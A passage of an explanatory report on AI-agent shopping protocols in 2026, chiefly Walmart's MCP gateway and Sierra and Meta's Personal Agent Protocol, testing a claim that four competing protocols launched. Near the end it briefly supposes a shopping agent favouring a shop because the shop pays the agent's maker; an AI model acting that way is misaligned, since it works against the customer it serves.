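# Agent-commerce protocols launched between May and October 2026, and Walmart's choice of the Model Context Protocol

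## What an AI agent needs in order to buy something

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person. Agents can now search shops, fill carts and pay. Since 2025, technology companies, card networks and retailers have been publishing protocols for these tasks, which are rules that let software from different makers exchange requests and answers. Commentators counted four competing protocols for agent shopping that launched between May and October 2026. In the same months, the e-commerce company Shopify opened its checkout tools to agents, and Walmart announced an Agent Gateway that runs on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a general standard for connecting agents to other systems.

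Whether two of these protocols compete depends on which part of a purchase each one handles. In the invented purchase used as an example throughout, a customer sets a $50 limit and asks an agent to restock some household goods, and the order comes to $42.

### The steps of a purchase

The agent has to find a shop that sells the goods and read its catalogue. The shop has to recognise the agent as a real customer's software and let it into that customer's account. The agent then fills a cart, gets the customer's approval and pays. The shop delivers the goods and, if something is wrong with them, handles the return.

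A hard budget makes reading a catalogue difficult, because the agent needs the full price, with delivery and tax, before it can compare anything with $50. If the $42 had been a shelf price, an unlisted $9 delivery charge would have pushed the total over the limit. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated probes sent to 330 merchants with online stores could determine the full total at 18 of them. The probes never opened a cart or a checkout page, and some sites blocked them, so the figure covers only what an agent can learn before it starts to buy, but that is when it chooses a shop.

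The agent also needs access to the customer's account, which the OAuth standard lets the customer grant without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing one: the application has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the customer can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other application as well. OAuth instead uses an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope of access and a particular lifetime. The customer signs in with the shop, or with a server the shop trusts, and approves the request. The shop or server then issues the token to the agent. The token gives access to the account but is not a means of payment. For the $42 order, it might let the agent see the delivery address and place orders, but not change the account's email address.

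Once the cart is full, somebody has to establish that the customer agreed to the purchase. The customer can look at the cart and press a button, or may have agreed in advance to, for example, anything under $50, in which case the shop and the bank need evidence of that agreement. For Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, the main questions that remain once an agent has access to a shop are whether the customer approved the merchant and the amount, and whether the approval has expired. Some payment protocols answer these questions with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer has allowed. Without something similar, there is little evidence of what was agreed. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed four large merchants in full and found no offer that the merchant had signed before the point of commitment, so the agent's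 own log was the only record of the terms.

To pay, the agent needs a credential that works at checkout without exposing the customer's card number. A payment token substitutes for the card number, and its issuer can limit the loss from theft by restricting the token, for example to one merchant or a maximum amount. Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a scheme for giving agents such restricted credentials. Each scheme works only on its owner's network, and according to Jones nobody has yet published an open standard that works across them.

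If an order arrives with a leaking bottle, the merchant of record is responsible. This is the business legally answerable for the sale, including refunds and disputes. If the shop holds that role, the customer's claim is against the shop, whichever company built the agent. The agent still needs a way to check the order's status and start a return.

### Operating the pages or calling tools

An agent can get through these steps in two ways. It can operate the shop's web pages as a person would, reading the page as a screenshot or text outline, choosing a click or keystroke, and then reading the page again. Or it can call tools that the shop provides, which are named operations, such as "search products", that accept defined inputs and return data. (The newer WebMCP lets the web page itself offer tools to an agent in the shopper's browser.) The great advantage of the first way is that it works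 on almost any site without the shop having to do anything.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared agents that used web pages with agents that used MCP tools under controlled conditions. The agents were given 91 tasks in four simulated shops, from finding a named product to completing a checkout. The averages below cover four AI models. "Tokens" here has a third meaning, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill for the use of a model.

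| Average per task | Web pages | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Tokens | 241,000 | 140,000 |
| Cost of running the model | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Tasks completed exactly | 57% | 62% |

The tools made the agents nearly five times as fast but only slightly more successful. The page-operating agents were slower because they took 23 steps on an average task, and the model had to process another page at each step. The gain in accuracy is harder to credit to the tools, because Steiner and colleagues gave the tool-calling agents a better search engine than the shops' own. On the 15 tasks that involved carts and checkouts, the better method depended on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all of them through the pages but only 73% with MCP tools, while the newer GPT-5 completed 67% through the pages and 93% with the tools.

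Long chains of small actions fail easily, because the same click has different effects on a product page and a pop-up, and one wrong step can make the rest fail. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) gives the example of IBM's CUGA, a leading browser agent, which completed 61.7% of the tasks in a standard test but only 35.4% of those that spanned several sites.

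Real websites are harder still. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, across 144 live sites, blocking the final request each time so that no order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. It used an average of $7.51 worth of computing per task, which would add more than a sixth to the price of the $42 order. Agents ran into anti-bot systems, filled in fields wrongly, or stopped just before the last step. The only agent listed for a newer set of tasks on TIGER-Lab's public *ClawBench* leaderboard often made mistakes in the form itself. It sent the right kind of final request in 48% of tasks, and the right contents in 18%. AI companies have released stronger models since the April study, so the scores have probably changed, but a better model does not remove a site's anti-bot system.

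An agent may ignore the tools it is given. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents could use either screenshots or tools to operate a computer, and even a reasoning model called a tool in fewer than one in four of the tasks where one was available. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that adding tools generally raised token use in three web-agent systems, most of all in the one with a very large tool library, where the agent spent extra steps looking for the right tool. This is a reason for a shop to offer a few well-chosen tools. An agent with good tools can still buy the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), six fairly small models that anyone can download put exactly the right goods in the cart in 30% to 54% of 100 test cases.

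### Why shops turn agents away

Shops have spent years learning to block automated visitors because some of them copy the catalogue, hoard scarce stock or test stolen cards. A shopping agent that operates web pages looks much like these visitors. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce (1/3)* (2026), an investor's survey of the field, notes that fraud checks rely on signs of a human user, such as typing rhythm, mouse movement and session timing, and an agent shows none of them. Zhang and colleagues recorded agents typing unnaturally and leaving no trail of mouse movements.

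De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested how websites treat agents that identify themselves, using a plain web client and an automated browser that both named themselves and their operator. Across 555 sites belonging to clients of two payment processors, neither could read the home page at 18.9%. Among retail sites, the share was 29%. In the four full assessments, three merchants refused the declared visitors on key pages. All three served the same pages to an AI assistant working inside a person's ordinary browser, with the person present and nothing in its requests to mark it as an agent.

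Developers therefore have a reason to conceal their agents, since an agent that identifies itself loses access to shops that would otherwise have served it. The law has not settled whether such concealment is acceptable. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to identify the agent in its requests. A shop that wants to admit only some agents needs either proof of identity that a fraudster cannot copy or a separate entrance for agents.

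### The Model Context Protocol

MCP can serve as that separate entrance, although Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems in general, not shops in particular. Granados (2026) writes that before MCP, a model without tools could only suggest steps, which the user had to carry out one by one.

A shop that adopts MCP runs an MCP server, a program that lists the shop's tools and runs them when an agent calls. On the other side is what the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* terms the host, the AI application that the customer uses. For the $42 order, the host first sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. One of them might be `search_products`, with a field for the search words and another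 for the highest price. The AI model picks that tool and supplies "laundry detergent" and 50. The host passes these on in a second request, `tools/call`, and the server runs the search and returns something like this:

```
{ "products": [
    { "id": "D-204", "name": "Laundry detergent, 2 litres",
      "price": 14.00, "currency": "USD", "in_stock": true }
] }
```

The product and the order are both invented. Every value has a label, so the agent does not have to work out which of several numbers on a crowded page is the price. A shop can also publish a schema for its answers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these exchanges, then requires the server to return data that fits the schema, and the host can check that it does.

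MCP's own access rules, built on OAuth, are optional, and a shop may well leave product search open to anyone. Where a server does require a token, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires it to refuse any token not issued for that server, so a token for the household-goods shop will not work at the pharmacy. An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes the server that issues tokens from the MCP server, which checks them. An agent can start with a token that only permits browsing and gain permissions later. If it tries to place an order, the shop can reject the call and specify the extra permission it needs.

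None of this is specific to shopping. The specification's main example is a weather report, and a shopping cart appears only in non-binding design advice. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in its July release, so the protocol itself no longer connects one request with the next. The advice is for a shop to offer a tool that creates a cart and returns an identifier, which the agent then sends back with every item it adds. The protocol treats that identifier as ordinary text.

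MCP handles approval in a similarly general way. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can also pause a call to ask for more input, which would let the shop ask the customer to approve the $42 total before it accepts the order. The client then repeats the call with the customer's "yes" included. That is enough for the shop to proceed, but MCP does not turn the "yes" into a signed record that a bank could check in a dispute three weeks later.

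MCP does not define a cart, a refund or a payment authorisation, and it has no rule about who is the merchant of record. A shop can build tools for its side of these, but it chooses their names, inputs and outputs itself. Steiner and colleagues tested this arrangement with four shops, each with its own functions and data format, which the agents had to interpret. They also tested NLWeb, an interface that runs over MCP but has every shop accept questions in ordinary language and describe its products in one shared vocabulary. Agents completed about as many tasks with NLWeb (64%, against 62% with the shops' own functions) and used roughly half the tokens.

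## Which protocols were launched between May and October 2026

MCP leaves carts, refunds and payment authorisations for others to define, and several groups have published protocols that do so. The four best-known ones all came out before May 2026, according to Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic Commerce Protocols*:

- the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a checkout standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, in September 2025
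- the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for proving that a customer authorised a payment, on 16 September 2025
- the Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), Visa's standard for recognising approved agents, on 14 October 2025
- the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers to cover a whole purchase, on 11 January 2026.

The Personal Agent Protocol (PAP), a standard for how agents find a business and sign in, is the clearest example of a protocol launched between May and October 2026. Two new payment specifications also appeared in or very close to those months. That makes at most three, so the count of four needs explaining.

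### The missing list

No published list of four protocols launched in those six months has turned up, so it is unknown who first counted four, when, or which protocols they meant. Commentary on Walmart's announcement and on PAP addresses other questions. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) asks who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) contrasts Walmart, which welcomes agents, with Amazon, which blocks other companies' agents. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) asks who would make money from PAP, and answers that it would be whoever sets the default permissions and whoever is present in the session when a payment is made.

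The four competing protocols that other writers counted were older ones. Ivinco's *The Protocol Wars* (2026) lists UCP, ACP, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's general standard for messages between agents. By "competing", Ivinco meant a contest to become the one standard everybody uses for AI shopping, as HTTP is for the web, though it also called the choice of protocol a sideshow. Synaptic describes a four-way race to define the standard that includes ACP, UCP and MCP. State of AI, reviewing the market as it stood in April 2026, counted four incompatible protocols, including UCP, but meant a narrower contest over merchants' feeds, the product data that shops send to shopping services.

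The count of four may have come from Ivinco's post, which lists four protocols and has an update dated October 2026, so a reader could have mistaken them for recent launches. It could also have come from VentureBeat, which named three competing standards, AP2, ACP and TAP, in the week that Visa launched TAP. Adding UCP the following January would have made four, all launched well before May 2026.

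Other sources count five instead of four. TinyFish's count covers payment protocols for agents that launched between September and December 2025, while Syndicate (2026), writing on 4 May, counted standards with overlapping lists of merchants. The totals vary partly because some writers include general standards such as MCP and A2A, while others count only protocols that handle money.

### What happened in the six months

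Some dates in the table below come from the people responsible. Walmart set out its plans in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Handa (2026) presented UCP's August release in slides hosted by W3C, the web-standards body. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) announced a PAP toolkit from the company Datalayer.

The other dates come from journalists and independent trackers. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) covers both PAP and Visa's link to ChatGPT, and *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (poppy.md, 2026) tracks the drafts of PAP. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) and *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (EconoTimes) cover Shopify.

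| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 May | The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launches its Agent Payments Protocol | First publication | Syndicate |
| June | Visa connects to ChatGPT | New partner | Dina |
| 16 June | Adyen announces Adyen Agentic | Product | Ecommerce Guide |
| August | UCP gets a new release | New version | Handa |
| 1 September | EMVCo publishes a draft framework for agent payments | First publication, as a draft | Ecommerce Guide |
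| 29 September (reported) | Shopify extends its browser tools into checkout | Product | Southern |
| 6 October | Sierra and Meta announce PAP | Announcement | Dina |
| 9 October | Draft 0.1 of PAP appears | First publication, as a draft | poppy.md |
| 12 October | Datalayer releases a toolkit for PAP | Product | Charles |
| 18 October (reported) | Shopify adds buyer-approved checkout for agents | Product | EconoTimes |
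| 21 October | Walmart announces Agent Profiles and the Agent Gateway | Product | Walmart |

An alliance is not a protocol, so the Agentic Payments Alliance, another arrival of August, does not add to the count.

Three other launches came shortly before May. On 5 March Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a specification written with Google for recording what a cardholder authorised. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* dates the other two to April, a developer kit from American Express and a Visa gateway that accepts several protocols.

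### The new specifications

Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced **PAP** on 6 October and released draft 0.1 of the specification three days later. The draft covers finding a business, signing in and maintaining a session. According to Dina, it lists payments only as a future extension. For the $42 order, the agent could use PAP to sign in to the customer's account but would need another way to pay.

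The Personal Agent Protocol (PAP) is also not limited to shopping. Its website uses the example of a hotel, where any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see reservations, and an agent needs the user's approval to book a room.

Version numbers make PAP's launch hard to date. Charles's toolkit had reached version 0.11 by 12 October, when the protocol itself was at draft 0.1. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the finished specification, appeared on 18 November, so counting version 1.0 as the launch might put it outside the six months. On 17 November, three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury were still publishing their PAP files in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

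**The EMV Agentic Payments Framework** comes from EMVCo, the body that maintains the big card networks' shared technical standards. EMVCo published a draft on 1 September and took comments until the end of the month. The framework covers instructions that apply beyond a single purchase, such as a repeat order or a monthly budget.

Suppose the customer in the example also allows the agent $100 a month for household goods. A payment token capped at $50 permits the $42 order, and two more such tokens could be issued just as easily for two more $42 orders. Each order is within its token's limit, but together they cost $126. To prevent this, somebody has to track spending against the monthly budget. EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services" for instructions of this kind.

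The draft also names two possible additions. One is "Know Your Agent", a phrase that echoes the identity checks banks make on their customers. The other is a marker showing that an agent was involved in a payment, which could help a bank investigate a disputed order. Ecommerce Guide cautions that a draft sets a direction and does not describe how card payments work today. Whether a framework for coordinating card networks counts as an agent-commerce protocol is also debatable, since a shop could not use it to show an agent a catalogue or take an order.

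**OKX's Agent Payments Protocol** is open-source software for agents that buy without human involvement. It runs on the Ethereum and Solana blockchains, so payments go directly from the buyer's digital wallet to the seller's, without a card network. The household-goods shop would have to accept cryptocurrency to take the $42 order this way.

The launch may have happened before May. Syndicate wrote on Monday 4 May that it had happened "this week", which could mean the last days of April. Google's AP2 is also called the Agent Payments Protocol, so a careless list could merge the two or mistake news about one for news about the other.

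### Adyen Agentic

Adyen, a Dutch company that processes payments for merchants, announced Adyen Agentic on 16 June. It called the product a "universal translator" across agent platforms and protocols, and named UCP, AP2 and ACP.

A translator is useful to shops because the protocols developed around different places to shop. Ecommerce Guide explains that OpenAI and Stripe wrote ACP for checkout in ChatGPT, while UCP serves Google's AI Mode and Gemini app. A shop that wants orders from both has to connect its checkout to each protocol and maintain both connections. Each connection is also another place where a price or stock level can stop matching the shop's records.

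A translation layer sits between the agent and the shop's checkout. For the $42 order, such a layer would have to do roughly the following:

1. The agent sends the list of goods and the delivery address in the format of its own protocol, for example ACP.
2. The layer converts the request into the form that the shop's checkout expects.
3. The shop works out the total with delivery and tax, and the layer converts the answer back so that the agent can compare $42 with the $50 limit.
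4. Once the customer has approved, the agent supplies a payment token, and the layer passes it on in a form that the shop's payment system can charge.

If another agent arrives using UCP, only the conversions change. The shop keeps one checkout and one set of prices.

Adyen lists two payment functions that matter to a shop. Token portability should keep payment tokens from being tied to a single system. Preserving the merchant of record means that a customer who receives a leaking bottle, for example, still has a claim against the shop, not Adyen.

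It is unclear how many merchants use Adyen Agentic. Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic Commerce Rails Are Shipping* treats the launch and other companies' announcements as evidence of where agentic commerce is heading, not of how widely it is used. Before Adyen's June launch, Visa had already applied the same idea in April with Intelligent Commerce Connect, a gateway that gives merchants a single connection for TAP, UCP, ACP and other protocols.

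Adyen Agentic does not fit well in a list of competing protocols because it translates between protocols and does not add a new set of rules for shops or agents to adopt. It is useful only as long as there are several protocols.

### Old protocols with new users

Some of the biggest events of the six months involved no new protocol. According to Dina, Visa's connection to ChatGPT in June let agents buy from about 175 million merchants. That figure does not measure how many purchases they made. The connection used TAP, which was then eight months old and already included Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay.

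UCP also expanded while keeping its name. Handa's slides show it extending from shopping to food ordering and lodging, with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Booking.com and Marriott among its supporters. At least 112 people had contributed to it since January, proposing more than 500 changes to its code and documents. A count of launches leaves out UCP's changes, though they might well have required more work from a merchant than a newly launched protocol.

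Shopify made two additions that open its own systems to agents through existing standards. The first, which Southern reported in September, uses WebMCP to let browser agents update the checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it. The second, which EconoTimes reported in October, is part of Shop MCP, which lets agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve. The shopper does not have to sign in.

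Walmart's announcement similarly fell short of a full launch. On 21 October the company said that Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own profile within a customer's account, would arrive within a month. Rijo found that the Agent Gateway was still an early, invitation-only programme for developers.

### How the total depends on the definition

The table below applies five definitions to these events. PAP counts once, although its announcement and first draft have different dates. Where a total has two values, the higher one assumes that OKX launched in May.

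| What counts | What qualifies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New protocols for agents dealing with businesses, drafts included | PAP | 1 |
| The same, plus new specifications for payments alone | PAP, EMVCo's draft, perhaps OKX's protocol | 2 or 3 |
| The same, plus new versions of older protocols | As above, with UCP's August release | 3 or 4 |
| Every event in the record, including products and new partners | All of them | 9 or 10 |
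| Protocols competing for agent shopping at the time, whenever they began | Ivinco's list of UCP, ACP, MCP and A2A | 4 |

The first definition is closest to what most people would understand by a newly launched protocol for agent shopping, and one protocol meets it. Payment specifications could reasonably be included, since paying is part of shopping, but that would bring the total to three at most.

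Under the third definition, the count can total four only if OKX's protocol launched in May and a revision of UCP counts as a launch. A revision of ACP, AP2 or TAP in the same months would raise the total to five or more, as would MCP's July release if general standards count. A commentator is unlikely to have chosen this definition deliberately.

Four protocols clearly fit the last definition, but none of them launched between May and October 2026. UCP, the newest protocol on Ivinco's list, was almost four months old when May began. If the commentators meant this definition, they were right that people saw four protocols as competing, but wrong that all four had just been launched.

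The new specifications also serve different purposes, so "competing" describes them poorly. PAP gets an agent into an account and leaves payment for later, EMVCo's draft covers cards, and OKX's protocol covers cryptocurrency. A shop could adopt all three.

New protocols also overlap with old ones. Dina calls TAP a rival of PAP, and both help a business decide which agents to let in. But Stripe and Shopify support both, which suggests they do not see a choice between them. Digital Applied (2026) describes a purchase in which the agent reads the catalogue through MCP, builds the cart with UCP and proves the customer's authorisation with AP2. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) likewise calls the result a "protocol stack" rather than a single standards war. The term "standards war" best fits UCP and ACP, because both define how an agent checks out and a shop may not want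 to pay to build checkout twice.

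## How an agent finds a business and signs in: the Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol (PAP) covers the start of a purchase, before there is a cart to check out. Sierra and Meta, which lead the work, also call it "Poppy". According to the PAP website, a company today either blocks an agent entirely, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. With PAP, a company publishes what agents may do on its systems, and each customer chooses how much of that to allow.

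Most of the details below come from draft 0.1. Version 1.0 came out in November and changed some of them.

### The discovery file

An agent that wants to deal with a shop first requests a file from a fixed address on the shop's domain, `/.well-known/poppy.json`. The address is the same everywhere, so the agent does not need a directory of shops or an earlier arrangement with this one. For the household-goods shop in the example, a file in the format of draft 0.1 might look like this:

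```
{
  "protocol_version": "0.1",
  "organization": {
    "name": "Corner Household Goods",
    "domain": "cornergoods.example"
  },
  "agent": {
    "protocols": [
      { "type": "poppy",
        "endpoint": "https://chat.cornergoods.example/talk" }
    ]
  },
  "auth": {
    "issuer": "https://login.cornergoods.example",
    "direct": { "scopes": ["poppy:read", "poppy:write"] }
  }
}
```

The `agent` part gives the address where the customer's agent can reach the shop's agent. The `auth` part names the server that handles sign-in and lists the available scopes, or kinds of access. If the shop has application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data directly, it lists them in the same file.

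Before anyone signs in, the agent fetches a second file from the sign-in server and makes two checks. The server's address must match the one in the shop's file, and the server must list the shop's domain among those it serves. If a fraudster copies the shop at another domain and points to the real shop's sign-in server, the agent stops because that server does not list the fraudster's domain. The checks don't stop a fraudster who also runs a sign-in server, because the two files would then agree.

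### From guest to signed-in customer

The agent starts as a guest. Dina's examples of what it can do without an account are checking stock and reading a returns policy. During the visit, it uses a session token, a short-lived signed record, for its API calls and conversations.

Datalayer's toolkit for PAP also protects against token theft. Charles writes that it ties the session token to a cryptographic key, and the agent has to prove with every request that it holds the key. A thief who copied only the token could not use it. Requests to an MCP server instead carry an ordinary token that works for whoever holds it, though only at that server.

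If the task needs an account, the customer signs in through OAuth on the shop's own page and chooses read-only or write access. With read-only access, the agent could look up which detergent the customer bought last time, but it would need write access to change anything. Access lasts until the customer or the shop revokes it, so the agent can return next month without another sign-in.

A business may also let the agent sign in with the customer's email address and password. This brings back some of the password sharing that OAuth was designed to avoid. Datalayer's toolkit reduces the risk by keeping the password from the AI model. A business can also set different scopes for each type of sign-in, so a shop could give read-only access to any agent that signs in with a password.

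### The website, the APIs or the company's own agent

A company can give agents access through its website, its APIs, its own agent, or any combination of these.

On the **website**, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to. The site then sets its own cookie and applies the customer's permissions to each page. An agent with read-only access could open the order history but not cancel an order. Agents still have to go through pages one at a time, as slowly as any other browser agent, but they no longer have a reason to pass for humans.

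For **APIs**, a company can use MCP or OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service's operations and their inputs. Each API keeps its own schema, so PAP standardizes how an agent finds and signs in to a business, but the tools still differ between businesses.

The **company's own agent** is for tasks that need a conversation. The two agents exchange text and structured data, and each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking. The customer can also take over and talk to the company directly. In an example on the protocol's website, a customer's jacket keeps out the rain but is not warm enough. The customer's agent asks the retailer's agent about a return and a warmer replacement, and asks the customer to sign in only when the retailer needs to see the order. A search tool would be quicker for restocking detergent, but a return often depends on answers to questions that nobody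 has built a tool for.

One session covers all of these. The customer's agent could ask the shop's agent about returns as a guest, sign in, and then order through MCP. The shop would see a single visit, and the customer would not have to repeat the problem at each step. The shop would also learn how its customers move between its website, its APIs and its agent.

The company behind the customer's agent can learn much more, because it sees visits to many shops. Datalayer's toolkit gives each business a different identifier for the same customer, so two shops cannot use the identifiers to match their records, but this does not restrict the agent's maker. Neely warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, which could support targeted advertising and charging different customers different prices. Meta, which makes most of its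 money from advertising, has such an agent, Muse.

### How far the $42 order gets

Under draft 0.1, the order would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the shop's discovery file and finds the sign-in server and an MCP server.
2. As a guest, it searches for the goods and checks that they are in stock.
3. The order needs the customer's saved address, so the customer signs in on the shop's page and grants write access.
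4. The agent fills a cart with the shop's own tools, and the shop returns a total of $42.
5. The agent has to pay, and the draft contains no method of payment.

The draft has no standard way for the agent to hand over a payment token or for the shop to check that the customer authorised $42. The purchase can still go through if the agent and the shop have some other arrangement. For example, Muse pays with saved cards through Stripe's Link service, according to Dina.

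The shop's ordering tool might also charge a card already saved in the customer's account. In that case, write access could be enough to complete the purchase, and the lack of payment rules would put the customer at risk.

### Write access without a spending limit

In draft 0.1, the customer can choose only between read-only and write access, and poppy.md lists finer limits as future work. The $50 limit therefore exists only in the customer's instructions to the agent. If the agent misreads the request and orders 12 bottles of detergent at $14 each, the shop receives a $168 order from an agent with valid write access, and nothing in that permission gives the shop a reason to refuse.

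The shop decides what write access covers, so the agent might also be able to change the delivery address or cancel another order. The access continues after the detergent arrives, so unless somebody revokes it, a mistake or a hijacked agent could cause trouble months later.

A shop can reduce the risk by asking for the customer's approval before every purchase. Datalayer's toolkit supports an extension for this called Operations. The shop proposes an exact action, such as delivering particular goods to a particular address for $42, and the customer approves that version. If a delivery charge then raised the total to $51, the shop would have to propose a new version for the customer to approve. The shop carries out an approved action at most once, so an agent that repeats a request after a dropped connection does not cause a second delivery.

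Operations also allows standing permissions with limits. For example, a customer could approve household goods up to $50 an order, which the basic draft cannot express. But the extension works only if both the agent and the shop have adopted it.

Version 1.0 has a different kind of finer permission. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* reproduces a sample file in which the company defines separate scopes for seeing orders, changing orders and managing saved addresses. The file describes each scope in plain language and can mark the changes a scope allows as irreversible. A customer could let an agent change an order without letting it manage saved addresses. However, none of the sample scopes sets a maximum amount. Signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still planned features in November.

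### Who is behind the protocol

Published counts of the founding group range from eight to ten. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) and Dina both name eight organisations: Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. The Korean account of version 1.0 adds NiCE, making nine. The tracker poppy.md lists ten by combining Sierra's and Meta's differing lists and including Decagon, a member of the working group.

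Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the launch lists. OpenAI joined on 9 October as one of 35 additional "design partners", along with Visa, Mastercard and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. When poppy.md checked two days later, the partner announcements did not name Anthropic, Google or Amazon, which blocks other companies' shopping agents from its store.

These absences matter because a discovery file is useful only if agents look for it. Any developer can still build on the protocol under its open-source licence, and one of its routes already relies on Anthropic's MCP. Being a design partner is also a limited commitment. Partners test the drafts and suggest corrections, and some have not released anything that uses PAP.

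Decagon, another maker of customer-service agents, addressed the same problem with the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT). Decagon and Instinct launched it on the same day as PAP, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). PACT covers an agent's identity and the authority its customer has given it when it deals with a company's agent. By 11 October, PACT had become an input to PAP's working group, so the two may merge.

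Counting PACT, two new protocols for agents dealing with businesses launched between May and October 2026. EMVCo's payment specification brings the total to three, and OKX's makes it four if it came in May. Only PAP and PACT addressed the same problem, and their makers were working together within days, so "four competing protocols" would be a poor description.

### From draft 0.1 to version 1.0

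PAP went through four drafts in a month (Lane, 2026, *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*). Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November, though the protocol's change log gives the 14th. By then the design partners had spent five weeks trying the drafts on real websites, APIs and agents.

The new version makes it easier for companies to start with the basic functions and add others later. Companies can also give agents more guidance and collect more feedback from them. Industries can add their own functions through extensions without changing the core protocol. Shopify helped write one for commerce. Another 60 design partners joined with the release, bringing the total to more than 100.

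The table shows the position in mid-November, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*.

| Company | Use of PAP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Every store publishes a discovery file automatically | Live, according to Sierra |
| Meta | Muse looks for a discovery file first on every site it visits | On for all Muse users |
| Mercury | Agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers | Live |
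| Turkish Airlines | Agents look up fares, flights and bookings, and search for upgrades | Live, but buying within the conversation is still in development |
| Synchrony | Agents might find products that suit a customer's budget and financing | Under study |

Shopify's step probably did the most to spread the protocol, because its sellers had to do nothing. But a discovery file only tells an agent where to go next. Some stores still published their files in version 0.4, so an agent also had to support that older version to reach them.

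Mercury shows how a company can supply the limits that PAP lacks. An agent can ask for a transfer, but Mercury sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy. A customer with a sensible policy is protected even if the agent makes a mistake. Because the protection comes from Mercury, the same agent may not face such a check at another company.

The best-documented test of the protocol itself is Datalayer's. Its toolkit includes software for both the customer's agent and the company, each in two programming languages, Python and TypeScript. All four pairings of agent and company passed all 91 test cases. This is good evidence that a developer can turn draft 0.1 into working software, but weaker evidence that separately written systems will work together, because one company wrote both sides and could have misread the draft in the same way twice. Datalayer also fixed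 problems found in an independent security review, but still lists some open security points.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Neely mainly objects that a protocol can settle who may enter without settling who is responsible when an agent gets something wrong. In the case of the 12 bottles, the shop can show that the customer signed in and granted write access, while the customer can show that they asked for much less. The agent's maker may reply that the customer chose to rely on the agent. All three could be telling the truth, and PAP has no rule for which of them pays for the return.

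Sierra and Meta do not appear to have replied to this objection. They could argue that responsibility is a matter for contracts and consumer law, and that OAuth has been useful for years without settling it. That defence is reasonable for a sign-in standard, but it becomes less convincing as PAP moves towards payments, where banks and shops need to know in advance who bears a loss.

The planned signed approvals would help with part of the problem. An approval for exactly 12 bottles at $168 would give the shop good evidence that it was right to send them, while an approval for a smaller order would leave it no excuse for sending 12. A signature would help less if the customer had relied on the agent's wrong description of the goods. It would also do little about an agent that favours a shop because the shop pays the agent's maker, a conflict of interest that Neely thinks the announcement neglects.

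Neely also advises businesses to ask who governs the standard, who can change its default terms, and whether an uncertified agent could still reach them. The open licence resolves only some of these questions. Anyone can build an agent that follows PAP, but each company decides which agents to admit, so a small developer could follow every rule and still have its agent refused.

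## How an agent builds a cart and checks out: the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

PAP can get an agent into a customer's account, but the agent then needs a way to fill a cart and check out. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) both define one. In each, the agent opens a checkout with the shop, the shop works out the price, and the agent sends a payment token. UCP covers more of the purchase, including what happens after the sale, but it lets payment companies decide how their tokens work, while ACP specifies the token in detail.

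### The shop's profile

A shop that uses UCP publishes a profile at `/.well-known/ucp`, much as a shop that uses PAP publishes a discovery file. For the household-goods shop, a simplified profile might look like this:

```
{
  "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "services": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping": [
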